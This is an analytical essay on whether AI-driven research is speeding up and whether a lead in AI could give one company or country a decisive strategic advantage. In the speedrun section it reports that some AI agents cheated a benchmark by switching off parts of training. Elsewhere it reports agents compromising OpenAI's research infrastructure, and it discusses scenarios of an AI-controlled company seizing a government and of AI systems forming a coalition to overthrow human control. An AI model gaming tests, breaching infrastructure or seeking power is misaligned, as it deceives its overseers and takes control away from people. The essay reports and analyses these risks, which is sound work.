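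There are signs that models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, then asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The test shows that newer models choose better than older ones, but not that they choose better than researchers, because Anthropic picked the 129 moments for the researcher's mistakes.

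### How much faster do people work?

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with AI on projects they would have done anyway. The result was a fourfold gain, the figure behind the earlier estimate of 9% per ECI point. If that figure is right, AI removes three-quarters of the time those projects would take without it.

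*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expresses doubt about that fourfold gain. According to a guess in another post on the blog, AI could write 90% of a company's code without even doubling its engineers' productivity, partly because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

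Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes are probably useful, but the estimate doesn't mean that Anthropic's research is four years further ahead.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, provides a more independent test. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR (2026) used the competition to compare people with AI agents by what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget above which people become more cost-effective than an agent.

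METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR got this figure by interviewing two of the most active contributors and having an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

The agents started from the record of March 2026 and could each spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human labour should improve it by about 4%. The best expenditure horizon was $3,300. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but most amounted to adjusting settings. Some agents cheated, for instance by switching off parts of the training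 just before the finish.

People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the competition, so the agents' contribution was tiny by comparison. Training had become about 33 times as fast, which equals roughly 350 successive improvements of 1%, at an average cost of about $700 each. METR estimates that the next 1% would cost about $2,500 of human work, more than three times the average, which suggests how steeply returns have diminished for people. However, METR warns that the $2,500 estimate is very uncertain.

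The newest models in the test were a generation old by August 2026. They also worked alone, while most researchers use AI as a tool. A skilled person with an agent should in theory do better than either alone, but this would need to be tested in an experiment, because METR's earlier work found that people sometimes did worse with AI than without it.

### Why early gains can mislead

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why an agent might look impressive at first and then contribute so little. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but an agent can reach only those below a certain height. The share of apples left on the tree is:

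h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here h is the share of apples within the agent's reach. For people, x_H is the money spent on their work and r_H is how quickly that work finds apples, while x_A and r_A are the same two quantities for the agent. Agent effort appears only in the first term, so no amount of it removes the apples beyond the agent's reach.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and an agent can reach 40 of them. For each $1,000 spent, humans pick a tenth of all the remaining apples, and the agent picks half of the remaining apples it can reach.

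| Money spent | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by an agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| $2,000 | 19 | 30 |
| $4,000 | 34 | 38 |
| $5,000 | 41 | 39 |
| $10,000 | 65 | 40 |

A comparison at $1,000 alone would misleadingly suggest that the agent is worth two people, because the agent picks only 10 more apples with the second $1,000 and about one more with the fifth. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents had contributed the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work to well-studied algorithms. They stress that running an agent twice doesn't double that contribution.

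This also helps to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up some code that trains a small AI. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Yet Opus 4.8, a later model, found only a 1.5% improvement in the speedrun, where volunteers had spent almost two years finding the easy improvements. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup in its own test depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Most of the algorithms that matter to an AI company have had years of expert attention, so the speedrun is probably the better guide to how much AI can improve them.

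In this model, each new agent brings a one-off jump, after which progress returns to the human rate. The loop would sustain itself only if the apples an agent picked made the next agent taller. Each doubling in the length of task an agent can manage would have to lead, without human help, to more than one doubling in the next generation. That could happen if there are plenty of apples just above the agents' present reach. The speedrun can't show whether there are, because its agents came from only a few generations of models and none of them improved its successor. The model also leaves out people who use AI to pick faster, and human discoveries that give agents new low apples to find.

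### Is AI progress speeding up?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities, the ECI, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before they answer. Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code at the time, so automated research is unlikely to have caused the speedup.

The ECI has risen fairly steadily since then, even though AI has taken over much more of the work. Epoch AI estimated the rate at about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025, and about 14 in data up to September 2026. If automation had greatly accelerated progress, one might expect some sign of it by now.

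But AI may have helped even though the line is steady, because research gets harder and progress might have slowed without it. The score of a model released in September also reflects research from months earlier, when Claude led far less of Anthropic's work. And companies were increasing their computing power throughout, which makes it hard to work out what any one input contributed.

Anthropic's own version of the index did bend upwards with Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company attributed the bend to advances by human researchers. The summary also reports that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score was less certain than earlier ones.

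METR's time horizon has a similar problem. It is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that a model succeeds on half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so models that are much better could all get a similar result. The data can be thin even below that limit. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell.

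Anthropic says that time horizons now double about every four months, compared with every seven months before. Its examples are four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. In these examples, the time horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second. They don't show progress accelerating as AI took over the coding, though three models are too few to establish a slowdown.

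### From faster work to faster progress

In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but both could be right if the doubling was brief or partly due to people.

The disagreement is largely about how much progress speeds up when staff work faster. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observes. If the observed gain is fourfold, staff would have to work 40 times as fast. Redwood Research's author is very sceptical of that figure and guesses that working five times as fast would be enough.

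These estimates may be closer than they look. Suppose a project consists of human work, which AI can speed up, and waiting for computers, which it can't. If human work takes up 62.5% of the time, making it five times as fast halves the length of the project. If it takes up 51.3%, people have to work about 40 times as fast to halve the length, and at 50% or less no speed is enough. So two people who disagree slightly about how researchers spend their time can differ eightfold on the speedup needed. In a note for METR, two of the economists behind the 9% and 15% calculation say that the most uncertain link in the loop is the extent to which more capable models speed up the discovery of better algorithms, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

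Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% requires less than a doubling. Even if staff overestimated their gain and it was really twofold, the loop would need to be only about four times as strong. Naam can point out that faster engineering isn't the same as faster research, and he sees little improvement in models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks.

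Even if Naam is right about the present, the gap he describes might not last long. If the strength of the loop doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years. But it might stop growing once AI had taken over the tasks easiest to automate. His argument is a good reason to doubt that an explosion has begun, but a weaker reason to think one is far away.

### The case for taking an explosion seriously

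Several people who know the laboratories well think the gap could close soon. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but say that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. The paper's 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

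They consider what would happen if AI did all the research. They estimate that, at today's running costs, OpenAI's computers could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if AI had reached expert level. They use central estimates of the research return ratio, r, of between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. All three are above 1, the level at which progress would speed up on its own, but two of the 90% ranges extend below it.

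Their calculation uses the three fields' average values, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress will be ten times as fast as today's after about a year and a half.

The value of λ looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but because of crowding, progress should be less than twice as fast. Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.39 for the chess program Stockfish. If λ were 0.4 and r stayed the same, the tenfold increase in pace would take about four and a half years instead of one and a half. AI would also have to become nearly a billion times as efficient in that time, and it might well reach a physical limit first.

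A likely reason for the high λ is that the estimate, like the earlier one for computer vision, attributes to researchers some of the progress that came from their extra computing power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high as well. They also list reasons r could be too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Their figure of a year and a half assumes that r holds and no other bottleneck appears, and they call the evidence on computing power mixed.

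Their date for automation is equally tentative. They say some extrapolations suggest AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. Over the 28 months until then, a 12-hour time horizon that doubled every four months would grow to about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, as it did before 2024, it would reach only about 190 hours, or five weeks. Models also fail half the time at tasks as long as their time horizon, and research projects often have no agreed test of success.

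### When companies hold back

Pauses in training have made the recent figures harder to interpret. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it further restricted Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities.

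In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. Looking only at the newest model would therefore have suggested a collapse in research that barely showed in total computing.

A slower rise in the ECI after such a pause could therefore be due to caution rather than diminishing returns. A sudden jump could also be misleading if a company releases several months of delayed improvements at once. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know when companies made their improvements as well as when they released the models.

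## Could a lead in AI become a decisive advantage?

When companies hold models back, outsiders also lose track of who is ahead. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if it let one company or country gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate everyone else.

For a lead in AI to become a decisive advantage, the leader would have to turn its lead in time into a lead in ability, and that ability into power over other people. It would then have to use that power before rivals copied it, caught up with it or combined against it.

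Diminishing returns could interfere with every step. If each gain in ability adds little to further research, the lead stays small. With a feedback exponent of 0.5, for example, a three-month head start leaves the leader only 4% ahead after ten years. If each gain adds little practical power, even a large lead brings only a modest advantage, and a group of slightly weaker rivals could probably outweigh the leader. And if improvements get harder to find, the leader slows down first. Near a ceiling on ability, it would nearly stop while everyone else caught up.

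### What is a three-month lead worth?

If AI research became ten times faster, a company with a three-month lead would be ahead by 30 months of ordinary progress. But this holds only if the company stays three months ahead, which depends on when its rivals speed up.

| | Gap in ordinary progress | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speeds up | 3 months | 3 months |
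| The rival speeds up three months after the leader | 30 months | 3 months |
| Both speed up on the same day | 3 months | 9 days |

In the second row, the leader's AI works only on the leader's own research. The rival needs three months at the old pace to build an equally good AI, and by then the leader has made 30 months of progress. In the third row, the gap in ability is no larger than before, perhaps because the leader sells its AI to everyone at once.

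How much 30 months of progress would help a leader depends on the practical returns to intelligence. About two years of ordinary progress took Claude from four-minute tasks to 12-hour ones. An advance that large could well be overwhelming in software or hacking, but it would help much less if the leader's plans depended on drug trials or building factories.

### How far apart are the developers?

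Since early 2024, no model has stayed in first place for long. GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, by Epoch AI's count. Between February 2024 and June 2026, seventeen models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. This count exaggerates how often companies overtook one another, because some models replaced others from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, for example, led for a combined 194 days. Some new leaders' margins were also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. But the race still looked close in September 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on a separate index.

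The gap is wider between these leaders and developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three in its previous estimate. It counted an open model as having caught up once the older closed model was no longer clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. That figure fits better with the average gap of 8 points, because the top ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, and at that rate a gain of 8 takes more than six months.

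Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Hacking ability may matter more for power than a general score does, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

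These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and companies often have better ones. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, but didn't plan to release it for months.

Secrecy hides part of a company's lead if the company keeps its models internal for longer than its rivals do. If only the leader waits six months before releasing a model, a public lead of two months hides a real lead of eight. If both companies wait six months, their public and internal models are the same number of months apart. A constant delay would also hide more progress as research sped up, because six months at ten times the usual pace is five years of ordinary progress.

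### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Even a gradual takeoff might let somebody gain a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano has predicted that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this for the sake of argument and still estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain such an advantage.

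He started with wars, guessing that if Germany as it was in 1939 had appeared in 1910, it would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world. Navies changed even faster, and he thought a single ship of a new type could sometimes have defeated all older ships combined. He concluded that at several points since industrialisation began, a 30-year lead would have been enough for a great power to take over the world. If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be enough, and at 100 times as fast, about four months.

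Kokotajlo thought a project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he argued that a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

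The 30-year benchmark is doubtful, as Kokotajlo partly acknowledged by saying he was no historian. Germany's advantage in 1910 would have come from aircraft, tanks, radios and the factories that made them. An AI company with 30 years' worth of better algorithms would have none of those until somebody built them. The Soviet bomb is also a mixed example, because the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not take over the world, either because it couldn't or because it didn't try.

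A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a different mistake and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose one project is 300 ideas ahead of another and each gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If both start gaining 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300-idea lead is less than four months.

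Kokotajlo had pictured AI projects as identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, they stay three seconds apart, even though the distance between them grows. But most of a project's ideas come from public research, which he compared to a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows only a little, and the leader's lead in seconds shrinks. In the example, the leader would have to get about 3,000 ideas ahead to keep its three-year lead. Kokotajlo thought this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

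He still thought that having 30% of the important research inside one company would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. This can be roughly checked against his benchmark of a 30-year lead. If the company keeps its 30% secret and everyone else shares the rest, the others progress at 70% of its speed. With research at 10 times the usual pace, the gap widens by three years of ordinary progress every year, and the company needs a decade to get 30 years ahead. At 100 times the usual pace, it needs one year. So even with such a large share of research, a company would need extremely fast progress or a large initial lead, unless a gap of less than 30 years were enough for a decisive advantage.

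Rivals could also pool what they know. Kokotajlo expected this to be difficult because he thought AI research depended heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. The research now depends much more on computing power, which companies and governments can share or withhold. But if a coalition took six months to agree on terms, a leader working at ten times the usual pace would make five years of ordinary progress in that time.

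### When does going it alone pay?

Benjamin Ross Hoffman points out in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that self-improvement gives one project a compounding lead only if self-improvement is the fastest route to better AI.

Suppose a project working in isolation could improve its AI by 5% a month, while one that sold its services and bought other people's discoveries could improve its AI by 8%. The isolated project's AI would improve exponentially but still fall behind. The faster project would depend on the rest of the economy for its progress, so it would struggle to leave everyone else behind.

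Hoffman's model assumes that a project has to develop its own software but can buy hardware. If software and hardware matter equally, the project should spend half its effort on improving its algorithms and half on earning money for hardware, even if hardware gets cheaper at a steady rate. As software becomes more important, the project should spend a larger share of its effort on its own algorithms, which brings it closer to the old picture of an AI improving itself alone.

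The condition is easier to meet than it may seem, because a secretive project can use public research without contributing to it. Investors can also pay for the hardware. Kokotajlo noted that DeepMind was losing roughly a billion dollars a year of its parent company's money. With enough backing, an AI could put all its effort into secret improvements. But most investors eventually want products, and once a company sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own systems on its answers.

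### Could one country outgrow the others?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how the leading country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until it makes up nearly all of the world economy. If growth keeps speeding up once output can buy machine labour, and larger economies grow at a higher percentage rate, the country with the largest economy at the start takes an ever greater share of world output.

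Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output, so the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc has to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold compared with everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to 73%.

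Forethought's illustration uses a steep curve, on which an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. This is the basic feedback equation with p = 2, applied to output instead of ability. The following calculation, which is not Forethought's, shows how much world output must grow for a leading bloc's share of it to rise from 55% to 90%.

| p | Growth in world output needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22-fold |
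| 1.5 | 220-fold |
| 1.1 | about 40-billion-fold |
| 1 or below | the bloc never gets there |

When p is only slightly above 1, growth still accelerates, but it would probably hit a physical limit long before the bloc dominated the world. The bloc's lead would therefore become decisive only if returns were strongly increasing.

No country makes everything it needs, so leaving the world trading system would be expensive. If leaving cut a country's output to a third, an economy that doubles every year would need 19 months to recover, but one that doubles every month would need only about seven weeks. A government might accept such a short setback in exchange for lasting dominance, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms.

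The most serious objection is that technology spreads. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting inventions from elsewhere. Forethought thinks that even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, made such systems easier to reproduce. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would want to sell their services to a German manufacturer, for instance, and the improved machines would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that these companies badly wanted to make. Forethought thinks a country could succeed only with a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps because a small group had seized power, or because an alliance wanted to exclude authoritarian states.

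Even a successful leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and the others would then catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could still stay ahead by using its temporary lead to claim lasting resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology.

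A decisive advantage would be much harder for a single company to gain. Forethought puts the rest of the world's productive equipment at about $400 trillion. A company that somehow acquired $1 trillion of equipment and doubled it every month would pass that figure in nine months. If the equipment doubled every year, which is closer to what Forethought expected just after AI reaches human level, this would take almost nine years. For all that time, the company's rivals would have to stay behind and the government would have to choose not to intervene. Forethought has since said that a burst of software progress might make faster doubling more plausible.

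### Deterrence and theft

Forethought deliberately left military intervention out of its analysis. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and a rival that can destroy your cities is hard to dominate even if its AI is years behind.

Suppose the rival can retaliate with 100 missiles. A defence that stops each one 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of stopping them all. To have a 90% chance, it has to stop each one 99.9% of the time. This is a case of diminishing practical returns, since a very good defence still gives the leader little safety. But the calculation assumes that each missile gets through or fails independently, and an AI that broke into the rival's command system might disable all of them at once.

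Deterrence works less well against a country that is only getting richer. A government would find it hard to threaten nuclear war over another country's growth rate, and by the time the growth became an obvious military danger, the threat might no longer work. Rivals who foresaw this might attack early or sabotage data centres, so an attempt at dominance could be dangerous even if it failed.

A company has no nuclear weapons, and its government could take it over. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a smaller organisation could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism "and maybe some skullduggery". The company would then gain the government's weapons instead of having to defeat them.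 The experiments in which AI outargued expert debaters give this scenario some support, though most of the effect wore off within months.

The leader also has to keep its AI to itself. Hanson has always expected leaks and sales to spread gains widely. A thief who copies a finished model gets the results of years of work at once, and Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably already penetrated those companies. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would fall behind again if the leader kept improving its AI and prevented a second theft.

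### Three dangers with different requirements

Even if no single project could dominate, people could lose control to many AI systems acting together, none of them far ahead of the others. Kokotajlo has come to worry that powerful AI systems could form a coalition and overthrow the existing order. To do so, the systems would need to have goals that differ from people's, hold enough of the important jobs and weapons, and be able to cooperate. In the interview with Rodriguez, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything, even if the companies were evenly matched.

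Change could also be too fast for institutions even if every AI did what its owner wanted and no one was ahead. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord warns that AI research done by AI may speed up abilities more than safety research or society's capacity to respond. Larger jumps between models would leave fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. If research goes ten times as fast as usual, a model that passes a three-month safety test is already 30 months out of date by today's standards.

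Diminishing returns protect most against dominance by one project, because that depends on its AI being more capable than everyone else's. They keep the leader's advantage small, limit what it can do with that advantage, and give others time to catch up. They protect much less against a coalition of AI systems, which could gain power through sheer numbers. They also do little to prevent rapid change, since progress that eventually slows can still be too fast for a few crucial years.

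When rivals catch up quickly, dominance becomes less likely, but there is also less time for a careful response. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best hacking models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. The gap may already be too short for some purposes. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before most users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

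In 2026 Kokotajlo's team proposed a way to deal with all three dangers. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and to check each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after about a decade of work to make AI safe and spread its power widely. Inspectors would have to examine systems inside the companies, because a project could break the agreement for months without releasing anything.
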